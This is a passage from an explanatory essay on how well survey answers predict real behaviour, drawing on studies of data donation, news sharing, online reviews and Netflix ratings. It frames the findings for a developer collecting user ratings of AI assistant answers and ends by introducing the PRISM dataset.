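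A consequence can also give people a reason to mislead. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that shoppers may answer strategically if they think their replies will affect future prices. The developer could promise to add a rating button if enough users say they will press it. The survey would have a real consequence, but a user who likes the idea of a button could say yes and never press it. The residents who vote for the park can't do this, because they will have to pay.

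### Bids that people have to honour

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, named after the three researchers who described it in 1964, makes honesty the best strategy by requiring people to act on what they say. For a mug, it works as follows:

1. A participant states the most she would pay, say $8.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, for example between $0 and $20.
3. If the price is $8 or less, she must buy the mug at that price. If it is higher, she can't buy it.

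Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays. Suppose the mug is worth $8 to her. Bidding $12 rather than $8 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $8 and $12, and then she pays more than the mug is worth to her. If she bids $5, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between $5 and $8.

The penalty for a small exaggeration is small, though. If her limit is $8 and every price from $0 to $20 is equally likely, bidding $12 costs her 40 cents on average, because she has a 20% chance of losing an average of $2. Bidding $9 costs her 2.5 cents on average. In general, misstating her limit by x dollars costs an average of x²/40 dollars, so she loses very little if she doesn't think hard about her bid.

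People also have to understand the bidding procedure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of stated to real amounts was about 20% higher in studies that gave participants practice before they made real bids. Practice may lower real bids by teaching people not to bid too much. If so, studies without practice underestimate hypothetical bias.

Researchers can make a choice experiment binding in a similar way, by picking one of a participant's choices at random and making her buy what she chose. All these methods need a product ready to sell, which is one reason companies ask hypothetical questions instead.

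Rating an AI answer has no price, but the developer could run the procedure in reverse by asking users to state the lowest payment they would accept for rating ten answers. She would then draw a payment at random and give it to everyone who had asked for that amount or less, in return for doing the ratings. This would measure how much of a chore users find rating, but it wouldn't predict how many would do it for free.

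### Correcting a survey with a small trial

To forecast unpaid ratings, the developer can check what a small sample of users do. Suppose she surveys all 10,000 of her users and 60% say they would rate answers. She then gives some of them a rating button for a month. In this trial, 20% of those who said yes rate at least one answer, compared with 1% of those who said no.

| Survey answer | Users | Share who rate in the trial | Expected raters |
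|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| No | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,240 |

The corrected forecast is 1,240 raters, or 12.4% of users. The survey's figure of 60% was almost five times that share. Halving the 60%, in line with Penn and Hu's average, would have given her 30%, which is still far too high.

The correction assumes that the users in the trial behave like others who gave the same answer. If she recruited volunteers for the trial, they would probably rate more than those others. The correction also assumes that the button, any reminders and the length of time will be the same after launch, and that people won't lose interest once the button is no longer new. Because of the question-behaviour effect, the forecast might not hold for new users who never see the survey.

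The 12.4% forecast is also subject to sampling error. If the trial included 500 people who said yes and 500 who said no, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.1 percentage points. A trial of 1,000 randomly chosen users with no survey would have a margin of about 2.0 points, so the survey adds almost nothing to this forecast.

The survey would be more useful for forecasting payment in another country where she can ask questions but can't yet offer the button. If 40% of people there said yes, the same rates would give a forecast of 8.6%. This assumes that a yes predicts payment equally well in both countries, which she could check only with another trial.

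### What a consequence could be for an AI rater

We can't tell from a forecast of how many people will rate answers whether their ratings will reflect what they want. Raters usually have nothing at stake, so a developer might try to give their ratings a consequence by telling them that the ratings will train the AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested how such information affects people in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down $2 out of $10 costs that player $2.

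Across five experiments, participants decided whether to accept splits proposed by other people or by an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, even when they could not benefit from the training themselves. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports that people gave up reward to do this.

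Participants later played again after the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept behaving in the new way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, but they didn't ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

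*Do people think fast or slow when training AI* (2025), by the same researchers, reports three more experiments on whether people change their behaviour intuitively or after deliberation. In these, the AI would learn to respond to proposals rather than make them. All this work comes from one team, so an independent replication would be valuable, especially one that used ratings of AI answers instead of splits of money.

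In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, having to buy the mug gives people a reason to report what it is worth to them. In these experiments, by contrast, the ultimatum game players already had real money at stake, and hearing about the training led them to give up some of it to influence how an AI would behave.

Treiman and colleagues see this as a problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn unbiased human preferences. They are right if the aim is to predict what people do when they aren't training an AI. But if the AI will propose splits to other people, the altered choices may be better evidence of how participants want it to act.

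A similar difference could arise with AI answers. A user who rates only for herself might give a high score to an answer that flatters her, but prefer a blunter one if she thinks her rating will shape what everybody gets. The developer could instead have the app continue the conversation from whichever answer she picks. This would give her a personal stake in the choice, much like that of a participant who has to buy the mug.

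The developer can test whether this matters by telling a random half of her raters that their ratings will train the assistant, then comparing the two groups' ratings. Each rater should stay in one condition, because the effect of the first message may persist.

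## Willingness to donate data and to share news, checked against what people did

Donating personal data to researchers, like rating AI answers, mostly benefits someone else. European law lets people download a copy of the data that a platform such as Facebook holds about them, and researchers increasingly ask people to donate that copy. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) asked people in Hungary how willing they would be to donate their data, and nine months later asked the same people to donate it.

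### From willingness to donation

In May 2022, 1,000 members of an online survey panel read about hypothetical studies that would collect their social media data. Each person rated their willingness to take part in twelve of these studies from 0 to 10. The studies differed in the platforms covered, the time required and the payment. In 2023 the survey company invited them to a real study, which required them to download their data from Facebook and Google, upload the files to a website and answer questions for about half an hour.

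The analysis covers 769 people who used Facebook regularly, had a Google account and were still in the panel. For the hypothetical studies most like the real one, which paid about $29, their average willingness was 5.1. In the real study, 62% accepted the consent form but only 21% donated their data.

| Where people stopped | Share of those invited | Average willingness in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the study's website | 19% | 4.4 |
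| Left before the consent form | 7% | 3.5 |
| Did not accept the consent form | 13% | 3.6 |
| Consented but did not start the upload | 17% | 4.9 |
| Started the upload but did not finish | 24% | 5.4 |
| Donated | 21% | 7.2 |

Kmetty and Stefkovics measured the association between willingness and donation with eta, which equals the size of an ordinary correlation when there are only two groups, here donors and everyone else. Eta was 0.28, so willingness explains about 8% of the variance in who donated. This correlation is far below Sheeran's average of 0.53 for intentions in general. The rarity of donation is not the main reason, because the correlation would have been about 0.7 if willingness had followed a bell curve and the most willing 21% had all donated.

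Among people who had answered 0, 7.7% donated anyway, compared with 34.7% of those who had answered 10. A recruiter would therefore need to invite about thirteen people who answered 0 to get one donor, or about three who answered 10.

Nine months is long enough for people to become less willing. The real invitation also described the task in much more detail than the hypothetical ones had, and some people probably changed their minds when they saw how much work it was. The 21% might also be higher than it would be in the general public, since people on survey panels are used to answering researchers' requests for a reward.

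### Who says yes and who donates

If everyone overstates their willingness by the same factor, a small trial is enough to correct the forecast. The forecast is harder to correct when the people who say they would donate are a different kind of person from those who do, and Kmetty and Stefkovics found signs of this.

Attitudes and personality best predicted who said they were willing to donate. The predicted chance of a high willingness score (7 or more) was under 20% for the people least open to new experiences and over 65% for the most open, but openness made no detectable difference to who donated. Education didn't predict willingness, but the predicted chance of donating rose from under 10% for people with the least education to over 30% for people with a degree.

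This matters more than the overall rate. Suppose a developer surveys 500 graduates and 500 other users, and 60% of each group say they would donate their chat logs, but only 30% of the graduates and 10% of the others do.

| | Said yes | Donated |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 300 | 150 |
| Others | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 200 |

Dividing the survey's total by three would give her the right number of donors. But she would still expect half of them to be graduates, when three-quarters are, and she could not detect this selection bias from the survey.

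A developer who had seen only the survey could also misjudge how to get more donations. In Hungary, people's views on how companies store and protect personal data predicted willingness but not donation. She might spend her budget on reassuring users about storage, even though the upload stopped many of them. Kmetty and Stefkovics suspect that education is a proxy for technical skill, although their measure of interest in technology didn't predict donation.

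The claim in the paper's abstract that the predictors of willingness and donation "did not overlap" is too strong. People who worried about how much data companies collect were less willing to donate and less likely to do so. Age predicted donation but not willingness, though the difference between its two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between education's two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but this is only moderate evidence because the study compared about fifteen predictors.

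A German study found more agreement between stated willingness and actual donation. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked 913 Facebook users for their data at the end of a survey. Of these, 725 (79%) said they were willing, and 345 of the 725 donated. People who trusted university researchers were more likely to say they were willing, and those who said so were also more likely to donate if they had this trust. Education did not predict either willingness or donation.

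Kmetty and Stefkovics suggest that the results differ because the Germans could donate straight away. The German participants had also already let researchers install tracking software on at least one of their devices, so probably few of them were very private or very nervous about technology. When participants vary less, it is harder to detect differences between those who say they would donate and those who do.

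Pressing thumbs up takes no technical skill, so education may matter much less for ratings than for data donation. Some other trait could matter instead, such as how much time people have or how annoyed they are. The developer can look for such traits by comparing everything she knows about the users who said they would rate with everything she knows about the users who did.

### Agreeing to a real request

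Most research on whether people would let researchers collect data from their phones' sensors has been hypothetical, according to *Sharing Data Collected with Smartphone Sensors* by Struminskaya, Lugtig and colleagues. Keusch and colleagues describe a few studies that recorded who supplied the data they had agreed to share. The table lists these studies alongside the German and Hungarian Facebook studies.

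| What researchers asked for | Agreed | Donated, of those who agreed | Donated, of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of phone screen time (Netherlands) | 76% | 15% | 11% |
| Teenagers' Instagram data (Netherlands) | 38% | 69% | 26% |
| Health data from iPhones (Germany) | 12% | about 25% | 3% |
| Health data from Samsung phones (Germany) | 14% | under 7% | under 1% |
| Facebook data (Germany) | 79% | 48% | 38% |
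| Facebook and Google data (Hungary) | 62% | 34% | 21% |

"Agreed" here means that people consented to a real request, so these figures leave out any gap between a hypothetical answer and consent. Even so, in most of these studies, more than half of the people who agreed never sent usable data. *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual ceiling at about 25% of respondents when the request comes at the end of a survey.

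Agreement is also a poor guide to which request will bring in more data. Twice as many people agreed to send screenshots as agreed to share Instagram data, but the number who sent screenshots was less than half the number who shared Instagram data. The participants and procedures differed, so the comparison is rough.

Technical problems seem to have caused much of the loss in Germany. Of the 41 people who explained why they had not donated to Keusch and colleagues, 83% described a problem downloading, extracting or uploading the files. They had agreed to donate only minutes earlier, so they are unlikely to have forgotten. Developers therefore have reason to worry about every extra step a willing user must take to rate an answer.

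### Which headlines people would share

Developers often care more about which answers users in general will favour than about what one user will do. The closest test of whether survey answers predict such general preferences concerns news. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, used two earlier surveys in which 993 Americans saw political headlines and said whether they would consider sharing them on social media. About half the headlines were true and half false, and some favoured each party.

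The researchers then searched Twitter for each headline and added up the tweets and retweets. Because these counts are extremely uneven, they used the logarithm. Headlines that more people said they would share tended to get more shares. The correlation was 0.44 across 67 headlines according to the abstract, and 0.47 across 68 according to the body of the paper. In the body's analysis, when the percentage of respondents willing to share a headline was 17 points higher, the headline had about ten times as many shares on average.

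With only 68 headlines, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.64. The correlation remained in several checks, including ones that controlled for whether headlines were true and how familiar they were. Familiarity matters because most of the sharing happened before the surveys, so people might have said they would share a headline because they had already seen it many times.

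The survey respondents and the Twitter users were different people, so the study can't show whether anyone who said they would share a headline did so. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they tested only American political news. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, a later paper, still cites the result to support asking people what they would share, in experiments on how a person's own opinions affect the answer. Those experiments are about individuals, so a correlation across headlines is weak support for the method.

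### Asking the same people

In a French experiment, *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2020) showed 2,537 Facebook users two misleading claims about the European Union by politicians from a far-right party. They then asked, "Do you want to share this article ... on your Facebook page?" Anyone who said yes immediately got a Facebook share button, so the experiment could compare each person's stated intention with what they did.

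Of the 302 people who said yes, 82 (27%) clicked the button. The next page asked them to confirm by clicking again, and only 21 did. Most people didn't follow through even though the question had named the act and the platform, and they could act on their answer within seconds. People who said no never saw a button, so the experiment can't show how reliable a "no" was.

The correlation of 0.47 for news sharing compares headlines, while the 0.28 for data donation compares people, so the higher figure doesn't show that people predict their own behaviour better for news. The survey can rank headlines correctly even if only a quarter of the people who say they would share a headline go on to do so, provided that fraction is about the same for every headline.

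### Why averages can succeed where single answers fail

The number of answers needed to average out personal differences depends on how much the headline itself matters. Suppose the variance in single answers is 100, with just 2 coming from the headline and 98 from people's politics, mood and general readiness to share things. When n people's answers are averaged, the headline's part stays at 2 because everybody saw the same headline, while the rest shrinks to 98/n if personal differences are independent.

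Reliability is the share of the variance in the averages that comes from real differences between headlines:

reliability = 2 / (2 + 98/n)

With 500 answers per headline, the reliability is 2/(2 + 98/500), or about 0.91. In general, the reliability is ns / (1 + (n - 1)s), where n is the number of answers per item and s is the share of variance due to the items.

| Answers per headline | Reliability |
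|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.91 |

A reliability of 0.91 means that if two separate groups of 500 people judged the same headlines, their averages would correlate at about 0.91. A single person's answer would correlate with a headline's general appeal at only about 0.14. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that simulated users reproduced a group's rankings but not individuals' choices.

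Averaging over many of one person's decisions also helps prediction. Mosleh and colleagues cite a study from the 2016 US election in which people's reports of how often they tweeted correlated at 0.47 with their actual tweeting. A person's total number of tweets reflects many small decisions, so a good or bad day affects it less than it would affect a single decision. Asking users how often they rate answers might therefore predict their behaviour better than asking whether they will rate the next one.

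### Reliable averages can still be wrong

A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid, meaning that it may not capture what it is supposed to. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If everyone understates their willingness to share gossip by the same amount because they want to look responsible, the average will be too low, and asking another 500 people will give an average that is just as low.

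Each headline in the surveys that Mosleh and colleagues used had roughly 250 answers or more. If differences between headlines explained 2% of the variance in answers, the average answers for each headline already had a reliability of at least 0.84. Asking an unlimited number of people would then raise the correlation with Twitter shares from 0.47 to only about 0.51. Most of the error in predicting shares must have had other causes, such as bots, the influence of whoever posted the story first, or biases that respondents had in common.

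The results for false headlines hint at a shared bias. Being false correlated at -0.54 with willingness to share a headline in the surveys, but at only -0.34 with shares on Twitter. Respondents may have wanted to look more careful than Twitter users are. One survey also told respondents that fact-checkers had examined most of the headlines, which could have made them more careful than usual. But noise in the Twitter counts weakens correlations, and 68 headlines are too few to settle the matter.

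The developer's survey about accuracy would have the same problem. If she asked 50,000 users instead of 500, she would learn more precisely how important users say accuracy is. But if most of them overstate its importance to sound sensible, the larger survey's result would still be too high.

Surveys also need many opinions if she wants an average for every answer. Ranking 1,000 AI answers at 500 opinions each takes half a million opinions, and she might as well collect ratings instead. A survey makes more sense for a short list, such as ten possible styles of answer, which would take 5,000 opinions.

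### Changing what people share

Many researchers use surveys to test ways of making people share less misinformation. They show some respondents a warning or a short lesson and check whether it changes what they say they would share. Mosleh and colleagues caution that a treatment that works in a survey might not work on Twitter, even if survey answers predict which headlines people share more. Twitter users may scroll past a message about accuracy that might lead survey respondents to answer more carefully.

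In the French experiment, a treatment changed both intentions and behaviour. Henry and colleagues showed a random third of participants a fact-check of the false claims and gave another third the option to read it.

| | Said they would share | Clicked the share button |
|---|---|---|
| No fact-check | 14.7% | 4.6% |
| Everyone saw the fact-check | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Optional fact-check | 10.8% | 2.5% |

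Intentions fell by roughly 30% and clicks by about 45%, so stated intentions correctly predicted the direction of the effect but slightly understated its proportional size. However, people saw the fact-check moments before deciding, and it addressed the same claims they could share. A message in a social media feed has to influence later decisions about posts its author has never seen.

In surveys, reminding people to think about accuracy typically reduces their intention to share false claims by 9% to 10%. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) placed similar reminders in the advertising slots of a random half of 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder cut the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. The researchers detected no effect over the full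 three weeks, in which users saw about three reminders.

On Twitter, reminders several times a day reduced the sharing of low-quality content by 3.7% among active users who had recently shared questionable content. Only about 60% of the users assigned to see the reminders saw one, and the estimated reduction for them was 6.3%. The effect was not significant in a further experiment with less active users, or when the researchers pooled all their Twitter experiments.

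The difference between 9% and these smaller effects is not all due to people misjudging their own behaviour. Survey respondents can't easily miss the message, and researchers know exactly which headlines are false. On Twitter, the researchers had to judge most posts by the website they linked to. The surveys seem to show the correct direction of the effect on habitual sharers but overestimate its size in practice.

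In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-second video about emotionally manipulative language as an advertisement on Twitter. In earlier experiments, the video had made people better at spotting manipulation and improved what they said they would share. The researchers expected viewers to post and retweet less angry or fearful content and fewer links to unreliable news sites, but they found no effect in two preregistered studies (the hypotheses and planned analyses were published in advance). In the first study, links to unreliable sites made up about 0.47% of posts with links, both among users assigned to the video and among those assigned to an unrelated one.

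However, at most 7.5% of those users saw the video. For privacy reasons, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and did not reveal which. About a quarter of the accounts it targeted watched the video. Even if the video had cut viewers' sharing of unreliable links by 10%, the whole group's sharing would have fallen by only 0.75%. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore don't interpret their result as evidence that the video fails to change behaviour.

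They also show that such noisy data can easily be misleading. When they compared retweets before and after the campaign, the apparent effects depended on how many hours they included, and some were statistically significant in opposite directions. This is a reason to be careful with the one-hour result from Facebook, although Lin and colleagues also reported the three-week result.

A developer who tests a reminder to rate answers would have an advantage over both teams, because her app can record exactly who saw it. She should randomly choose which users see the reminder, then count both groups' ratings over a period of several weeks that she set in advance. If she only asks users whether the reminder makes them more likely to rate, she may learn the direction of the effect, but she won't know whether it lasts beyond the first hour.

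## Who leaves ratings on review and recommendation sites

Hotels, shops and streaming services have long relied on voluntary ratings, and their records show who leaves them and when. A developer who adds a thumbs-up button to her AI assistant will also depend on volunteers.

### Asking people whether they would write a review

Beldad and Voutsas (2018), in *Understanding the Intention to Write Reviews for Mobile Apps among German Users*, asked 203 app users how far they agreed with statements such as "I will frequently submit reviews for mobile apps in the future". People reported stronger intentions if they thought well of writing reviews, if people around them wrote reviews, or if reviewing let them express their feelings or made them feel important. Neither finding reviews easy to write nor the prospect of rewards such as free upgrades made a detectable difference.

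The researchers did not check whether any of the 203 later wrote a review. Much of the research they build on also stops at intentions, for example to upload videos or post anonymous comments. Such surveys can't show how many people who plan to write a review go on to do so. The average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour in general is a poor substitute, because posting can be very rare. One of the four statements about intention was also very weak, because someone could honestly agree that they saw no problem in writing a review soon without planning to write one.

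This survey does not show that ease is unimportant. Its three questions about ease and control did not fit together well as a single measure, and if nearly everyone finds reviewing easy, ease can't explain why only some people intend to do it. Records of customer behaviour suggest that effort and invitations matter a great deal.

### How many customers post

In *From booking to rating activities*, Nicolau, Bigné and colleagues (2025) followed 3,047 bookings of tours and other activities in the Canary Islands on the travel site GetYourGuide. Customers rated 759 of them (25%) and added a written comment to 369 (12%). They were more likely to leave a rating if they had paid more or booked further ahead. Expensive activities also got higher scores, so other things being equal, the average posted rating would be higher than if every customer had left one.

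Hotel guests posted far less often than GetYourGuide customers. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied guests who had answered a hotel group's private satisfaction survey. Among guests whom the company did not invite to post a public review, about one in 200 posted one on its website. The website required a title and at least 50 characters of text, whereas GetYourGuide accepted a score alone, so effort may explain part of the difference.

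Pressing thumbs up takes less effort than either. But most people care more about a holiday than about one chatbot answer, and they take holidays far less often than they read chatbot answers.

### Strong feelings and frequent reviewers

Customers who post reviews tend to give extreme scores. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that on most platforms a large share of scores were at the ends of the scale, usually the positive end. To test whether this was partly because people choose which experiences to review, and not only because most customers are very happy and a few are very unhappy, the researchers asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited or the last book they had read, and others to review the one they would be most likely to review. Students who could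 choose gave more one-star and five-star scores.

People who seldom post seem to be the most selective about what they review. In a comparison of Yelp reviews of the same restaurants, one-star and five-star scores made up 57% of the reviews by infrequent reviewers and 36% of those by frequent reviewers. A person who reviews almost every meal will include many mediocre ones.

Ratings depend on customers' expectations as well as on product quality. Ho, Wu and Tan (2017), in *Disconfirmation effect on online rating behavior*, studied the difference between how good customers expected a product to be and how good they found it. Customers were more likely to post a rating when this difference was large, and their scores exaggerated it, so pleasantly surprised customers scored a product higher than their own opinion of it warranted. Infrequent raters were more susceptible to this effect. If the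 same holds for AI, a user who expects a chatbot to fail at a tax question might reward an adequate answer, then stop doing so once she is used to adequate answers.

Other people's ratings can also affect who posts. *To post or not to post* (Möller-Herm, Gottschalk and Mafael, 2025) reports seven experiments in which frequent posters preferred to post when their opinion differed from most earlier ratings, because they saw disagreement as a chance to show who they were as reviewers. Infrequent posters saw disagreeing as socially risky and were reluctant to do it. A developer can largely avoid this problem by not showing users how others rated an answer.

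Anyone who collects ratings has to decide how much weight to give the most active raters. If ten users rate 100 answers each and 500 users rate one each, the ten supply two-thirds of the ratings. Every rater could get equal weight, but that would still leave out people who never rate.

When people choose what to rate, a large collection of ratings can be less useful than a small survey. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl asked 146 people to rate popular songs, skipping any they didn't know, and compared the averages with the songs' sales ranks on Amazon. A model using the survey averages and release dates explained 17% of the variation in sales rank, while one using Amazon's average ratings and release dates explained 0.4%. The comparison covered only 39 songs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The survey asked people to rate particular songs, so it supports collecting ratings from people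 who haven't chosen what to rate, but not replacing ratings with general questions about what people value in music.

### Inviting everyone to post

An obvious remedy is to ask for reviews from customers who would otherwise stay silent. In Karaman's study, the hotel group invited a random quarter of guests who completed its private survey to post a public review. All 389,789 guests in the data had already given a private score from 1 to 10, so Karaman could compare those who posted with those who didn't. Her statistical model implies the following chances of posting.

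| Private score | Without an invitation | With an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 43% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Among guests who weren't invited to post, those who had privately given a 1 were more than six times as likely to post a score as those who had given a 7. Invitations cut that ratio to 1.6, so the distribution of posted scores became much closer to that of private scores.

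Invitations to leave a review did not make the average more accurate. Karaman estimated that a typical hotel's average private score was 4.41 on a five-point scale, while its average public score would be 4.51 if it invited every guest and 4.49 if it invited none. Delighted guests accepted invitations more often than lukewarm ones, which kept the average too high. Without invitations, delighted and angry guests were both over-represented, and the two errors partly cancelled, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the improvement from invitations.

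Invitations may change the average elsewhere. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse, 2017) compared reviews written after an emailed invitation with uninvited reviews at four online retailers. According to Karaman's account of the results, the uninvited reviews were more negative. An invitation's effect on the average probably depends on whether a company's uninvited reviewers are mostly angry or mostly pleased.

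The high acceptance rates in the hotel study are unlikely to carry over to an AI assistant. Guests had just finished a survey, and Karaman suggests that agreeing to this small request made them more willing to agree to a larger one. Only about 2% of guests answered the emailed survey, so even if half of them accepted the invitation, that would be about 1% of everyone the company emailed. The private scores also come from this 2%, who may not represent the other guests.

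Uninvited reviewers also changed their scores more. Of those who had privately given a hotel 2 out of 10, which corresponds to one star, 40% posted a higher score in public, compared with 4% of invited reviewers. Uninvited reviewers saw the hotel's existing average while they wrote, and Karaman found that they moved their scores towards it. However, the company had pre-filled the matching star rating for invited guests, so some may have left it unchanged out of inertia.

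### The arithmetic of selection

A small difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied people react can reverse the apparent result. Suppose an AI assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are satisfied and react 1% of the time, while 300 are dissatisfied and react 4% of the time. Dissatisfied users would then leave about 12 reactions for every 7 from satisfied users, even though most users are satisfied.

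| | Users | Reaction rate | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 700 | 1% | 7 positive |
| Dissatisfied | 300 | 4% | 12 negative |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.9% | 19 |

Seven of the 19 reactions are positive, so satisfaction appears to be 37% when it is really 70%. Every reaction is honest. Karaman gives the general rule:

share among reactions = share among users × (group's reaction rate / average reaction rate)

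For satisfied users, this is 70% × (1/1.9), or 37%.

If the developer knows the reaction rates, she can reverse the calculation by dividing each count by its rate. Seven positive reactions divided by 0.01 gives 700 satisfied users, and 12 negative reactions divided by 0.04 gives 300 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction is 70% again. She needs only the ratio between the rates to find this percentage. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to react, each negative reaction should count a quarter as much as a positive one. The 12 negative reactions then count as 3, and 7 out of 10 is 70%.

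Normally she doesn't know the rates. To work out how often dissatisfied users react, she would have to divide their reactions by the number of dissatisfied users, including those who said nothing, and that number is what she is trying to find. The same 19 reactions could come from 368 satisfied and 632 dissatisfied users who all react 1.9% of the time, and she couldn't distinguish the two cases using the reactions alone.

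Collecting more reactions of the same kind won't correct this bias. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, warns that collecting more reviews reduces random noise but may increase selection bias.

Weighting has limits even when the rates are known. With only 19 reactions, the corrected figure of 70% would have a 95% range of roughly 48% to 86% from chance alone. If a group reacts only once in 1,000 times, each of its reactions has to represent 1,000 users, so one accidental tap can distort the result. Weighting can't correct for a group that never reacts.

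### Songs people chose and songs assigned at random

A study of internet radio shows how to estimate the missing rates. In 2006, listeners to Yahoo!'s LaunchCast could score songs from 1 to 5 to influence what their personal station played. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) reports on 35,786 listeners who joined the study through an invitation link in the player. Most of the analysis covers 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten of the study's 1,000 songs.

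The researchers first asked listeners about their rating habits. About 65% said that how much they liked a song affected whether they rated it. Listeners also said how often they rated songs they hated, disliked, felt neutral about, liked or loved.

Each listener then rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random from the 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. The researchers compared these scores with the ones the same listeners had given while using the service normally. Scores of 4 and 5 were many times less common for the random songs.

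The difference seems to come mainly from which songs had ratings, rather than from listeners being harsher because they were in a study. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had scored the same song both ways, and the two scores agreed well.

The researchers used the random ratings to estimate how often listeners had rated songs at each level of liking. Suppose listeners would rate 10% of random songs a 5, and Yahoo!'s records contain a 5 for 2% of all possible listener-song pairs. Listeners must then have rated 2/10, or 20%, of the songs they would give a 5. The table compares the researchers' estimates, from 400 listeners, with what listeners said about themselves.

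| Opinion of the song | Said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated share they had rated |
|---|---|---|
| Hate (1) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5) | 94% | 22.5% |

Listeners correctly reported that they rated loved songs most. But a loved song was 16 times as likely as a hated one to have a rating, while their answers suggest that the two should have been almost equally likely to have one.

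Listeners may still have described themselves accurately. The survey covered what they did when they heard a song, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs, including those they never heard on LaunchCast. The service played songs that suited their earlier ratings, so a listener could rate every hated song she heard and still leave few low scores. Something similar could happen with an AI assistant if people stop asking it about subjects on which its answers have disappointed them, and a survey about when users press the button would not reveal this.

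To test whether the estimated rates improved predictions, Marlin and colleagues trained two models on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had volunteered, then tested them on the random songs. A standard model assumed that ratings were "missing at random", which means that, given the observed ratings, whether a song's score was missing did not depend on what that score would have been. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.21 points on the five-point scale. The model that used the estimated rates was off by 0.71, a reduction of 41%.

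When the researchers had the model learn the rates mostly from the volunteered ratings, it still beat the standard model but did not come close to 0.71. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as 2s. The successful version needed only about 4,000 random ratings, ten from each of the 400 listeners. A developer could copy this design by asking a small random sample of users to rate randomly chosen answers, then using their scores to weight the thousands of reactions that others volunteer.

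She would have to persuade nearly all the sampled users to respond, or the sample would have a selection bias of its own. She should also repeat the exercise whenever she redesigns the button, since a new design can change the reaction rates.

### Netflix's change from stars to thumbs

Netflix made such a redesign in 2017, when it replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down. Todd Yellin, then a vice-president at the company, told reporters that thumbs had brought in 200% more ratings in a test. Choosing between two buttons takes less thought than choosing among five stars.

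Netflix also thought that people misunderstood the stars. The number beside a film showed how much Netflix predicted that viewer would like it, but many viewers took it for an average of other people's scores, as on a shopping site. A thumb looks more like a way to tell Netflix what to recommend.

Yellin's other reason was that stars did not match what people watched. Viewers might give a serious documentary five stars and a silly comedy three, yet watch the comedy far more often. Netflix had come to rely more on viewing than on ratings. The stars may have measured how good people thought a film was, which is reasonable to ask about but a poor predictor of what they will watch.

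A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records less than a star rating, because people give the same thumbs-up to a film they quite liked and to a favourite. Netflix partly fixed this in 2022 by adding a "two thumbs up" button for titles people love.

The threefold increase doesn't show that the ratings became more representative. In the example of the 1,000 users, a simpler button that tripled both reaction rates would produce 21 positive and 36 negative reactions, so satisfaction would still appear to be 37%. If the button instead raised only the satisfied users' rate, from 1% to 4%, the reactions would show the true 70%. A developer testing a new button should therefore compare its ratings with those of a random sample, as well as count how many more it brings in.

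## PRISM: what people say matters in AI answers and what they rate highly

Once users are rating AI answers, the developer can check whether her survey could have predicted which ones they would rate highly. The best public data for this come from PRISM, which links survey responses to ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* how they collected the data in November and December 2023.

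### How the researchers built PRISM

The PRISM researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first filled in a survey. Eight of its statements began with "It is important that an AI language model" and then named an attribute, such as being safe or well written. Participants responded by moving a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". The researchers hid the score, from 0 to 100, so that people wouldn't anchor on it in later answers.

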